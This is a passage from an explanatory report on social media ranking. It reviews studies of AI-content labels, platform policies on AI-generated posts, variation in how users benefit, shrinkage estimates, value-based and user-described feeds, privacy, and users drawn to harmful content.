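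Changing a post's actual source without telling readers can have much less effect. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) showed readers unlabelled posts that AI had altered and found no significant effect of the AI involvement. However, the paper warns that when a prompt adds new material instead of only changing the style, the post can seem more credible even though nobody has verified the additions.

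Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, varied both whether a face was AI-generated and how it was labelled. First, 169 people rated AI-generated faces online, and the researchers kept the faces on which raters largely agreed. Then 30 people in a laboratory looked at AI-generated and real faces labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or shown without a label. Some labels were false. The researchers recorded brain activity with scalp sensors and tracked where people looked.

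Brain responses to the AI and real faces were equivalent on all three measures. Adding any label increased an early response associated with attention, and a false label increased a later one associated with reconsidering what one has seen. Labels did not change the third measure, emotional response. People looked at labelled faces more often but for less time at each glance. The actual source affected only the length of each glance, which was shorter for AI faces whatever the label.

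The paper concludes that the faces gave viewers no reliable clue to their origin. That is hard to reconcile with the response to false labels, because viewers without such a clue would have nothing to reconsider. The researchers had also tried to select AI faces that people consistently recognised as artificial. The study had only 30 participants, and it is better evidence that labels affect how people look at a face than that the source makes no difference. It also did not measure whether seeing the faces benefited anyone.

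### Liking a work and believing a person made it

Most posts have no reliable label, so users form their own beliefs about who made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test from 2024 in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were by AI. The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures that participants most often named as their favourite were both by AI.

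People tended to think that a human had made the picture they liked best. They said this about their own favourite 76.6% of the time, while other participants said it about the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, the gap was 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and similar for AI-made and human-made pictures.

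Even the participants who were most negative about AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most positive group. In every opinion group, between 33.5% and 40.8% of people named an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each one. With each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human. Yet the AI poems had higher ratings overall. Readers rated the poems they believed were human higher than those they believed were by AI, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other participants who the author was.

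There are at least two explanations. People may enjoy a work more because they think a person made it, or they may decide that a person made it because they enjoyed it. An earlier experiment with images randomised which judgement came first and found that the order made no difference, so the explanation can't simply be that one answer influences the next in a single direction. The picture test can't establish which explanation is correct, and its participants were volunteers who read one blog.

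The result is a reason to be cautious about asking feed users to detect AI. YouTube has tested a pop-up that asks how much a video feels like AI slop, a common name for low-quality AI-generated material. If people attribute what they dislike to AI, their answers will partly measure dislike. The answers could still help YouTube find bad videos, but it would be unfair to treat them as evidence that a particular creator used AI.

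These experiments give little support for penalising AI content in general on the ground that it is less enjoyable. They give more support for honestly disclosing its origin. Someone who wants to see human art doesn't get what they want if their favourite piece came from an image generator, and most people can't tell the difference even by looking carefully.

### What platforms now penalise

In 2026 several large platforms changed how they treat AI-generated material. Their rules differ in whether they penalise AI origin, failure to disclose it, or low quality.

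| Platform and date | What the platform does | What it penalises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube, January | Reduces the spread of low-quality AI content | Low quality |
| Snapchat Spotlight, July | Stops recommending wholly AI-generated videos | AI origin |
| LinkedIn, July–August | Tests a way for members to report "AI slop" | Low quality, with signs of AI use as a clue |
| Instagram profiles, August | Limits unlabelled profiles that feature an AI-generated person | Non-disclosure |
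| Facebook and Instagram, 2 December | Limits realistic AI content that lacks a required label | Non-disclosure |

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting AI slop a priority in a letter on 21 January. The company planned to build on its existing systems against spam, clickbait and repetitive content, according to Android Central's *YouTube will help creators use AI in 2026*. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported that Mohan also promised to support good AI content. YouTube says in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that an AI label alone does not affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money.

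YouTube's July guidance bases what can earn money mostly on quality. For example, it excludes videos that repeatedly show animals in distress, whether or not AI made them. One exception is that channels can't earn money from videos in which AI characters pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics. This applies even if the advice is sound, so YouTube is penalising the false identity. A channel that earns nothing may still reach viewers, though, because losing income is different from demotion.

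Snap's rule is the only one of the five aimed directly at AI origin. The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight* explains that people can still upload wholly AI-generated videos, but Snap no longer shows them to anyone who doesn't already follow the creator. Videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools remain eligible and carry a label. Snap says it aims to reward people's creativity rather than reject AI, and admits that no detection system is perfect.

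It can be hard to decide whether a post is "wholly" AI-generated. A creator may write a script, generate every picture with AI and narrate the result themselves. Sekwenz examines a draft European code that has one icon for content AI generated with no human control beyond the prompt, and another for existing work that AI partly altered. Sekwenz argues that this still leaves borderline cases, such as face swaps and extended backgrounds.

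LinkedIn's approach relies more on users. Its product chief, Hari Srinivasan, concedes that slop is "hard to define" and explains that user reports will help tune the company's models (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn offers the option to report AI slop*). LinkedIn also plans to tell authors privately when readers think a post is inauthentic or relies heavily on AI. Srinivasan wants people to be able to keep using AI to refine their own thoughts. The findings about favourite pictures suggest that some authors will receive this notice for dull posts they wrote themselves.

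Instagram's August rule concerns who appears to be behind a profile. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that accounts featuring an AI persona must use the label "AI-generated profile" or become ineligible for recommendation. Creators who appear as themselves and use AI tools don't need the label.

Meta extended the requirement to individual posts on 2 December. It promised to notify creators when it limits a post for lacking the label, according to the announcement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Creators can restore the post's eligibility by adding the label, or ask for a review if they think Meta is wrong. Meta stops recommending an account to new people if it repeatedly breaks the rule. The rule covers realistic images, video and audio, but not obvious fantasy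 or minor edits. Meta's earlier help page had exempted images.

### Incentives to admit using AI

Penalising AI origin and penalising non-disclosure give creators opposite incentives. Suppose a video would normally reach 100,000 people through recommendations, the platform detects one in three undisclosed AI videos, and it does not recommend any video it penalises. These numbers are invented, although the detection rate is close to the audit's figure for deepfakes.

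| What the creator does | Expected reach if AI origin is penalised | Expected reach if non-disclosure is penalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admits using AI | 0 | 100,000 |
| Hides it | About 67,000 | About 67,000 |

A creator who cares only about reach should hide the AI under the first rule and disclose it under the second. But if the label drives away more than a third of viewers, hiding the AI gets more reach under both rules. One creator interviewed by LeeYouk feared that viewers would see the label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

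More detailed labels might reduce that fear. LeeYouk's system lets creators mark which parts of an image AI produced and explain why, and it displays their past disclosures. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used these histories to judge whom to trust, but they did not always trust a picture when they approved of its disclosure. Few people may look that closely in ordinary use. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reported over a trillion views of AI labels on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024 and over 60 million clicks or other actions on them, roughly one action for every 17,000 views.

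Labelling is also a small part of what platforms report doing about synthetic media in the European Union. Sekwenz counted about 153 million explanations that platforms filed between September 2023 and April 2026 for restricting such content. About 130 million concerned removal, 19 million demotion and 1.4 million labels. These are counts of filings rather than separate posts, and platforms may have restricted the content for reasons other than its AI origin.

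### Original work and faceless channels

Facebook promotes original videos over copies. According to Tubefilter (2026), the company reported that views and viewing time for original Reels roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. That suggests the policy changed what people watched, but not that they benefited. Originality also matters because a copy can take the audience that would have rewarded the original creator. However, a copy may be just as useful to viewers who have never seen the original.

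Platforms can't easily observe originality or human effort, so they use signs that are easier to detect. The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports complaints that YouTube now favours videos with a person's face on camera. Many human creators never appear in their videos, because they prefer anonymity or because they make narrated explanations or ambient recordings. These "faceless" channels existed long before AI video generators, but these tools have made the format very cheap to mass-produce.

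In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 mass-production channels with a combined 35 million subscribers. The Next Web argues that later changes to ranking also hit faceless channels that had never used AI. Doctor NOS, a creator who appears on camera and has 1.7 million subscribers, said most people making similar videos without showing their faces were losing their income. YouTube judges whole channels, so a pattern in recent uploads can stop every video on a channel from earning.

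This evidence comes from creators' accounts rather than a comparison of similar channels with and without faces, so it can't establish how large the effect is. YouTube's written rules give these accounts some support, because they allow reused material in videos that mainly feature the uploader. But the rules also allow it if the creator explains what they added, so showing a face is not a formal requirement.

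If the complaint is right, YouTube is using a face as a proxy for human authorship. Some creators are already getting around this by hiring cheap on-camera presenters, who make a video look more human but no more useful. Meanwhile, a physiotherapist who films only a patient's back could lose viewers, even though the demonstration doesn't need a face.

Reviewers could ask that physiotherapist for unedited footage or proof of qualifications, either of which would be better evidence than a face. But people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, and the company acknowledges that its reviewers can't check them all.

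## How benefit differs between users, and how a feed can learn it

A physiotherapist's video of a sound back exercise does nothing for someone whose back is fine, and may do nothing for someone whose pain has a different cause from the one the exercise treats. A platform that ranks by benefit therefore needs to know how much benefit varies between users, and whether it can learn enough about each user to act on the differences.

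### The same use, different effects

Most research on this question measures time on social media rather than particular posts. For years, studies mainly reported an average effect, which was usually small. An average near zero could mean that social media affects nobody, or that it helps some people about as much as it harms others. To tell these apart, researchers have to follow people over time and compare each person with themselves.

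In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 people aged 14 and 15 on their phones six times a day for a week. Participants reported how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour, completing 2,155 surveys, about 34 each. The researchers checked whether each person was happier than usual after passive use (looking at what others had posted or sent without responding). On average there was no clear difference, but 46% felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse, and 44% felt about the same.

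The percentages are rough. "About the same" meant a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10, but a correlation calculated from 34 surveys has a standard error of about 0.17, so an unaffected teenager could fall outside that range by chance. The researchers therefore also tested whether people differed by more than chance would produce, and found that they did for passive use but not for active use such as sending messages.

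van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, followed more people for longer. Every evening for 100 days in early 2023, 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 reported how long they had spent on their three most-used platforms. They also rated how happy they had felt that day, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends. They completed 44,211 diaries, about 92 each. The table shows how their ratings differed on days when they used social media more than usual.

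| What they rated | Lower | Little or no difference | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 64.3% | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Satisfaction with themselves | 71.8% | 19.8% | 8.4% |
| Closeness to friends | 58.0% | 29.2% | 12.7% |

About one adolescent in seven had opposite results on different measures, such as feeling closer to friends but less happy.

These results are much more negative than those from 2020, partly because the later study counted any standardised effect beyond 0.05 as a difference, half the earlier threshold. If the effects on happiness follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.10 would have put roughly 48% of adolescents in the "lower" group, 5% in the "higher" group and 47% in between, which is still far more negative than in 2020. The studies also compared different periods, an hour in one and a day in the other, and different platforms. The earlier participants chose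 from a list that didn't include TikTok. In the later study, 71% of TikTok users gave lower ratings on at least two of the three measures, and no higher rating on the third, when they spent more time on it. The reverse was true for 46% of Snapchat users.

van der Wal and colleagues call these differences effects of social media, but their design can't establish that. Participants reported their use and their mood on the same evening, so a teenager who had a miserable day at school may have gone home and watched TikTok because of it. The analysis took account of the previous day's mood, but not of what else happened that day.

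An experiment described in the paper gives better evidence about content. De Vries and colleagues showed adolescents Instagram posts with a positive slant. The posts made those who often compared themselves with others feel worse and the rest feel better. Both groups saw the same posts, so the difference must have come from the viewers. A later study, *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026), found something similar outside the laboratory. It linked rising depressive symptoms in early adolescents to how strongly they reacted to people who seemed better off, not to how much they used social media.

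The benefit users get from posting also varies. In the survey part of *The Differential Effects of Public and Private Active Social Media Use* (2026), public posting was associated with higher well-being, mainly among adolescents who felt well supported online.

All of these studies concern adolescents, and adults may differ from one another less, or in different ways. But the studies make it unlikely that one benefit score per post could be right for everybody.

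### Splitting benefit into parts

Statisticians have a standard way to describe this kind of variation. They treat each rating as a sum:

benefit = overall mean + post effect + user effect + user-by-post effect + noise

The overall mean is the average benefit across all users and posts. The post effect is how much better or worse than average a post is for users in general. The user effect is how much more or less a user gets out of posts in general than the average user does. The user-by-post effect is the part of the benefit specific to a particular user's pairing with a particular post. Noise is the variation caused by things that would change if the same user rated the same post on another day, such as their mood.

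Here is post A on a scale from 1 to 5, with invented numbers.

| Part | User with a sore back | User with a healthy back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Post effect | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| User effect | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| User-by-post effect | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Benefit, apart from noise | 4.3 | 2.9 |

A universal score is the same for every user, so it can capture only the post effect. It would rate post A slightly above average for both users, although one gains a great deal from it and the other would be better off with something else.

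The user effect doesn't change the order of anyone's feed, because it adds the same amount to every post the user might see. It matters only for comparing one user's benefit with another's. A platform most needs to know how large the post effects are compared with the user-by-post effects.

Statisticians measure the size of each part by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the post effect has a variance of 0.2 and the user-by-post effect a variance of 0.5. For any one user, the stable differences between posts then have a variance of 0.7, and a perfect universal score captures

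0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29

or 29% of them. If both effects follow bell curves, such a score would pick the more beneficial of two random posts about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. That is useful, but better raters or a better language model could not improve on it, because the score is already perfect. Only information about the user could.

If the two variances were swapped, a universal score would capture 71% of the differences. That figure may be more realistic for qualities such as accuracy, since a false report of a hospital closure misinforms nearly everyone who believes it.

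To estimate the variances, a platform has to compare ratings that share some of the parts.

1. When two users rate the same post, their ratings have only the post effect in common. The covariance between such ratings, which measures how far they rise and fall together, estimates the variance of the post effect, 0.2 in this example.
2. When one user rates two different posts, the ratings share only the user effect. Suppose their covariance is 0.3.
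3. When one user rates the same post twice, some weeks apart, the ratings share everything except noise. If their covariance is 1.0, then the variance of the user-by-post effect is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

Platforms tend not to ask users to rate the same video twice, because the second rating seems a waste of a survey. Without repeat ratings, a platform can't tell a lasting difference between users from a passing mood, and it could put a lot of effort into trying to personalise the feed to noise. Repeat ratings can also mislead, because users who remember their first answer may simply give it again, which makes the lasting differences look larger than they are.

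### Learning from a few ratings

Suppose our user with the sore back has rated four exercise videos at an average of 4, while the average for all users is 3. She may benefit from such videos more than most people, or she may have happened to see four good ones when she was in a good mood. A platform would often be wrong if it either trusted her average completely or ignored it.

The usual compromise is called shrinkage, because it pulls each user's own average towards the average for everyone. The weight on the user's own average is

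weight = between-user variance ÷ (between-user variance + noise variance ÷ number of ratings)

The between-user variance measures how much users' true averages for exercise videos differ. Noise here includes differences between individual exercise videos as well as changes in mood. With a noise variance of 1 and a between-user variance of 0.25, the weight after four ratings is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1 ÷ 4), or one half. The platform's estimate for our user is therefore 3.5.

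The next table shows the expected squared error of three ways of estimating her true average.

| Ratings | Weight on her own average | Error using only her average | Error using only everyone's average | Error after shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

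When a user has given only one rating, relying on it alone produces four times the error of ignoring it and using the average across all users. After four ratings, her own average is as accurate as the average across all users, and combining the two halves the error. By 36 ratings, other users' ratings add very little.

Few users will ever give 36 ratings of one kind of post, or even four. A platform that divides its content into 20 kinds needs 80 survey answers from a user before the user's own ratings on every kind count as much as the overall average. It can estimate benefit more accurately by shrinking towards the average for similar users instead of the average for everyone. If the variance between users who have searched for back exercises is only 0.10, the expected error after four ratings falls from 0.125 to about 0.071. But the platform may pick the wrong group. In Brown's example,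 Farah may have seen posts for conservative Muslim women because of where she lived, and the average of a group she didn't belong to would have been a poor starting point for her.

Learning how content changes someone's life is harder than learning how they rate it. Suppose a platform showed our user exercise videos on 50 randomly chosen days, left them out on another 50, and asked each evening how she felt. Choosing the days at random keeps the comparison from being distorted by bad days that cause more scrolling. But if her mood varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2. If the true effects on different users have a standard deviation of 0.1, about the spread in the Dutch diaries, the best estimate for her would give her own result a weight of only 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or 20%, after more than three months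 of daily surveys. The rest would come from other people's results.

Feeds can therefore learn what individual users say about posts, given enough ratings, but they will usually need data from groups of users to learn about effects on well-being.

### Ranking by a user's own values

Another way to learn about users is to ask what matters to them in general, which takes far fewer answers than rating posts one by one. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built and tested a feed that uses this approach in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*.

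The researchers used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and power. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's equality, reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers chose this list because it covers a wide range of motives, describes the trade-offs between them, and has been tested in many countries.

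The feed works in three steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post's text, images and links, and scores it on all 19 values. A score of 0 means that the post doesn't express the value or contradicts it, and 6 means that it expresses the value strongly.
2. Each user has 19 personal value weights between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that the user wants to see more of a value, and a negative weight means less.
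3. The system multiplies each value score by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × value 1) + (weight 2 × value 2) + … + (weight 19 × value 19)

It sorts the posts by this sum and keeps their original order if there is a tie.

Suppose our user gives weights to four values and leaves the rest at 0. The value scores below are also invented.

| | Independent actions | Equality | Power | Pleasure | Score |
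| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her weight | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | |
| A, physiotherapy exercise | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.25 |
| B, angry political clip | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| C, AI-generated cooking clip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |

The political clip gains 2 points for equality and loses 3 for power, so it comes last. The order is A, C, B, which matches her reflective preferences.

A weighted sum is easy to understand, but it favours posts that express many values at once, because each positively weighted value adds to the score. It also can't represent conditional preferences. A user who wants posts about safety and caring only when they are political can't request that with 19 separate weights.

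### Two tests of recognition

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own values. In March 2025 they recruited 141 American users of X. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's "For You" feed, and each participant filled in a 57-question survey that measures how important each of the 19 values is to them.

Participants then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts from the same pool of up to about 270. One was in X's order, and the other ranked the pool by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Participants chose the feed they thought contained more content reflecting that value. Each person did this four times, with a different value and new posts each time.

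Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, and 37% got all four right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time, but those ranked by interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting others) only 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

In a second experiment in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves. Each value had a slider, and people could watch their feed change as they moved the sliders. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that could move at most one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They then tried four times to pick out the feed ranked by their own settings.

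Overall, they were right 63.4% of the time. People who had moved one slider were right in 72.6% of trials, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Among the latter, the number of sliders moved made no clear difference.

Random guesses would be correct half the time, so these figures overstate how often people recognised their feed. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise it, they recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and 27% in the second. Most people who set several sliders apparently couldn't see the effect of their choices, which makes it hard for them to notice and correct a mistake.

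The 47 people who could use every slider were not moving them at random, since their settings generally agreed with their survey answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their value-ranked feeds were very different from X's, and put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order as X did. The average Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.06.

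Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. Their tau of about zero is only weak evidence for this, because shuffling the posts at random would produce the same result. It shows that the value-ranked order is different, but not that it is better. X had also chosen every post in the pool, so the comparison doesn't cover posts it had left out.

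In their analysis of content, pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in X's order, and values focused on oneself were more than twice as strong as those focused on society. When users set the weights, values concerned with other people's welfare increased most.

### Recognising a value and benefiting from it

Neither experiment showed that users were better off with the value-ranked feed, or even that they preferred it. Participants could recognise a feed full of posts about caring just by knowing what caring looks like. They saw each feed briefly in a single session and were not asked a week later whether they were glad to have seen it.

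People also don't always benefit from reading about what they value. A user who values achievement might turn that slider up and see a stream of other people's promotions. If she tends to compare herself with others, she may feel worse for it, like the adolescents who saw positive Instagram posts. A nurse who cares deeply about suffering may already see enough of it at work. In both cases, the feed can follow the user's values accurately and still make her feel worse.

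Value scores don't measure quality either. A video of a dangerous back exercise could express independence and pleasure as strongly as post A and would then receive the same score of 3.25.

The method fits best with the view that a feed should help people live by the desires they endorse. On that view, a feed full of content that reflects a user's considered values may be good for her even if she doesn't enjoy it. The weights should still come from her choices about the feed rather than from a general personality survey, because what people value in life and what they want to read are related but different.

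### Different people see different values

The first step, where GPT-4o decides which values a post expresses, has a further problem. The model's scores were on average 0.95 points away from the mean human rating, while a typical person's were 1.07 away. This suggests that the scores match the average reader's judgement well, but a feed serves individual readers, who may judge the same post differently.

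*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much readers differ in the values they see in a post. After training and a short test, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts for the same 19 values. One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed equality and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some read the post as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers.

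For each post, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values. The average correlation was only 0.20. This measure exaggerates disagreement, because most values score zero on most posts and a small change in score can move a value many places in the ranking. It is more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much people disagree.

| Whose ratings a person's own are compared with | Average correlation |
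| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts where raters agreed | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

To adjust the model, the researchers needed to learn about each person quickly. They used ratings from an earlier round, in which 51 people had all rated the same 30 posts, to find the 25 questions that best captured how people disagreed. Every participant in the main study answered these questions. A separate model for each value then combined a participant's answers with the trained GPT-4o's scores to predict what that participant would see in a new post.

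When a feed can collect only a few survey answers, it is a good idea to choose questions that people answer differently, because a question that everyone answers the same way provides no information about the individual, however important its subject.

Epstein and colleagues emphasise that the adjusted model improves on agreement between two people by 66%, but most of that gain came from predicting the average reader better. The individual adjustment raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, or about 14%. That improvement is worth having, but 25 questions is a lot to ask before someone can use an app. The answers also show only how a person reads posts, so the platform would still have to learn which posts benefit them.

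### Telling the feed what to show

Several companies now let users describe what they want instead of leaving the system to infer it. These controls differ mainly in how much they let users express and how much effort they take to use.

Instagram's tool, Your Algorithm, shows users a list of topics they probably like, inferred from their activity, and lets them change it. Instagram first tested it on short videos in October 2025, then added it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026). Starting from a ready-made list saves effort, but users begin by correcting inferences from their past behaviour, so someone who has never clicked on a back exercise has to think of adding the topic herself.

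Facebook went further in October 2026 by letting users add or remove topics, or type a request in their own words, with both the main feed and Reels responding immediately (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". This could be the most useful part, because "Not interested" on an exercise video could mean that the user dislikes the presenter, has already seen the video or no longer has a sore back, and the feed should respond differently to each.

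Bluesky's Attie, unveiled in March 2026, builds a whole feed from a plain-language description. It was invitation-only at first, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026).

There is better evidence about Bonsai, a similar research system that El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues built at Princeton for Bluesky users (*Bonsai*, 2025). *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) presents it as a way to study what people do when they can create their own feeds from scratch. Bonsai makes a feed in four stages.

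1. In the planning stage, the user describes the feed they want. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules, such as "include research posts" or "never show politics", and the user can edit both.
2. In the sourcing stage, the system collects recent posts from the chosen accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds.
3. In the curating stage, a language model gives each post a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the rules, and the system removes those that score 0.
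4. In the ranking stage, the system ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity. Each post earns points for its place in each ranking, and the user chooses how much each ranking counts.

Facebook and Instagram add a user's requests to a system that also predicts engagement, but Bonsai never learns from what its users click. Bonsai considers a post's popularity only as far as the user allows, and that popularity depends on everyone's reactions rather than the user's own.

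Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Seven people judged 60 posts each to check how well the feeds followed instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as not relevant, and 7% as posts the rules should have excluded.

Participants liked being able to press "like" to encourage a friend without getting more posts of that kind. Some followed academic colleagues out of politeness and were glad that their colleagues' posts no longer filled their feeds. One could now see researchers' work without their political posts, after muting 30 keywords had failed.

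The main drawback was effort. Four of the fifteen worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few changes and were content. The other six found that their first feed fell short, and either gave up or built a different one. Some also found it hard to put their wishes into words. One wanted a feed that matched their sense of humour but couldn't describe it. Another wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people couldn't escape the war.

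El Malki and colleagues acknowledge that all but one of the participants were academics and that Bluesky's ordinary feeds are weaker than those of larger platforms, which made it easier for Bonsai to do better. The study measured whether feeds matched people's intentions but didn't test whether people benefited from them. The researchers warn that large companies could offer such tools as "user agency theatre", in which a control that hardly anyone uses helps to defend an unchanged feed. Since few people use any control besides following, a company could do this without weakening the control.

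A hybrid would require less work from users. Several of Bonsai's participants wanted to combine written instructions with examples or reactions, and a platform could adapt shrinkage to do this. It would start from what the user requested, instead of from the average for all users, and adjust its estimate as ratings came in. If our user says she wants help with her back, the estimate for exercise videos might start at 4 rather than 3. Several poor ratings would then lower it without her having to rewrite the request.

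### When needs change

If post A works, our user will eventually stop needing it, but a feed that has learned her preferences well may keep showing her back exercises for months.

Even people's general responses to social media seem to change. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, studied the same 297 Dutch adolescents twice, six months apart. Each time, participants answered up to six short surveys a day for three weeks. Their average happiness stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two periods, but the link between their social media use and their happiness hardly carried over, with a correlation of 0.11. About half moved between the groups that felt better, worse or no different after using social media, and only 3% felt worse in both periods.

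A Covid-19 lockdown fell between the two periods, so these six months were unusual. Some of the apparent change must also be measurement error. Participants completed about 97 surveys in the first period and 73 in the second, and estimates from so few answers would shift even if nobody had changed. People's responses may therefore be more stable than the correlation suggests, but the study still shows that a label such as "benefits from social media", based on three weeks of surveys, is a poor guide to the same person half a year later.

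A feed can adapt by giving old ratings less weight. Suppose a user rates four exercise videos a month and each rating loses half its weight every month. Her ratings never carry more total weight than eight new ones, because 4 + 2 + 1 + … approaches 8. With the variances used earlier, her own average then counts for at most two-thirds of the estimate. If ratings lose weight faster, the estimate adjusts sooner when her back recovers, but it is also noisier. The right speed depends on the subject, because an interest in cooking may last for decades, while an interest in removing a wine stain ends within a day.

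Stated preferences go out of date too, and a written request doesn't expire on its own, so the platform could ask after a few months whether it still applies. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people revisit their value settings whenever they choose, and adding a button to mark a post that "aligns with my values". They prefer this to constantly monitoring users to infer how their values have changed.

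### What the platform would have to know

The differences between users that matter most are often the ones they are least willing to share. Ranking post A correctly requires knowing about an injury. Value weights that favour tradition and reject novelty hint at a person's religion or politics, and a request to see less about pregnancy may reveal a miscarriage.

Platforms probably can't identify vulnerable users from less personal data, such as how long they spend online. *Problematic social media use and psychosocial conditions* (2026) found that about 8% of adolescents combined problematic social media use with high stress and related physical complaints. Another 14% had the stress and complaints without the problematic use. Time online did not distinguish the groups. To identify the 8%, a platform would need more personal data, such as what they search for late at night.

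It would also often be wrong, because the group is small. If a classifier detected 80% of the group and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else, nearly six in ten of the adolescents it flagged would not be in the group, and the platform would hold a damaging guess about each of them.

Asking users what they want means the platform doesn't have to guess in secret, but it still creates a record of their preferences. A platform could reduce the privacy risk by storing value weights and requests on the user's phone. Its servers would send a few hundred candidate posts with their value scores, and the phone would do the final sorting. This would help protect the user's stated preferences, but the company could still learn a good deal about the user from what they watched.

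Users could also state a goal without the reason for it. "Show me gentle exercises" gives a feed most of the information it needs without disclosing whether the user has a fracture, is pregnant or is 80 years old. A gentle exercise may still be unsafe for some of these users, so they would still need to read the warning.

### Users who choose what harms them

Personalising a feed from a user's answers assumes that they are some guide to what is good for her. This fails for a user with an eating disorder who seeks out dieting videos and sincerely rates them 5 out of 5. Shrinkage makes the problem worse, because each rating moves the estimate away from that of the average user, who may find the videos mediocre, and towards her own. After 36 ratings, the platform gives her misleading answers 90% of the weight. Plain-language controls can have the same effect faster, since she can ask for more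 dieting videos directly.

*Connected but at Risk* (2025), a review of research on young people, suggests that harm is more likely when susceptible adolescents use social media in particular ways, such as focusing on appearance or getting into conflicts. Susceptible adolescents include girls in their mid-teens and those who already have symptoms or tend to dwell on bad feelings. The harm may come through lost sleep, harassment or unfavourable comparison with others. The effects are modest on average, and much of the research can't separate cause from consequence.

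More answers to the same survey question won't correct the estimate. The platform needs different evidence, such as what she says a week later about how she has been eating and sleeping, or a limit she set when she was feeling better. If she once asked not to see dieting videos, the platform has good reason to honour that request when she starts searching for them, or at least to check with her before dropping it. This respects her choices while recognising that they conflict. Honouring earlier limits doesn't help someone who has never set one and doesn't think she is ill.

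For her, the platform could limit how far any user's preferences can change the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest such a rule to stop people from shutting out values they disagree with. Users could raise or lower how much a value appears in their feed, but only within a range based on what other users see. A similar rule for dieting videos might cap the amount in anyone's feed at the 95th percentile across users. The platform would not have to diagnose anybody, and the user could still search for the videos.

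The rule would still allow quite a few dieting videos, because the limit depends on what other people watch rather than on how much she can safely see. It would also affect people with good reasons for an unusual feed, such as a dietitian who follows the subject for work.

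## Adding benefit up within a user and across users

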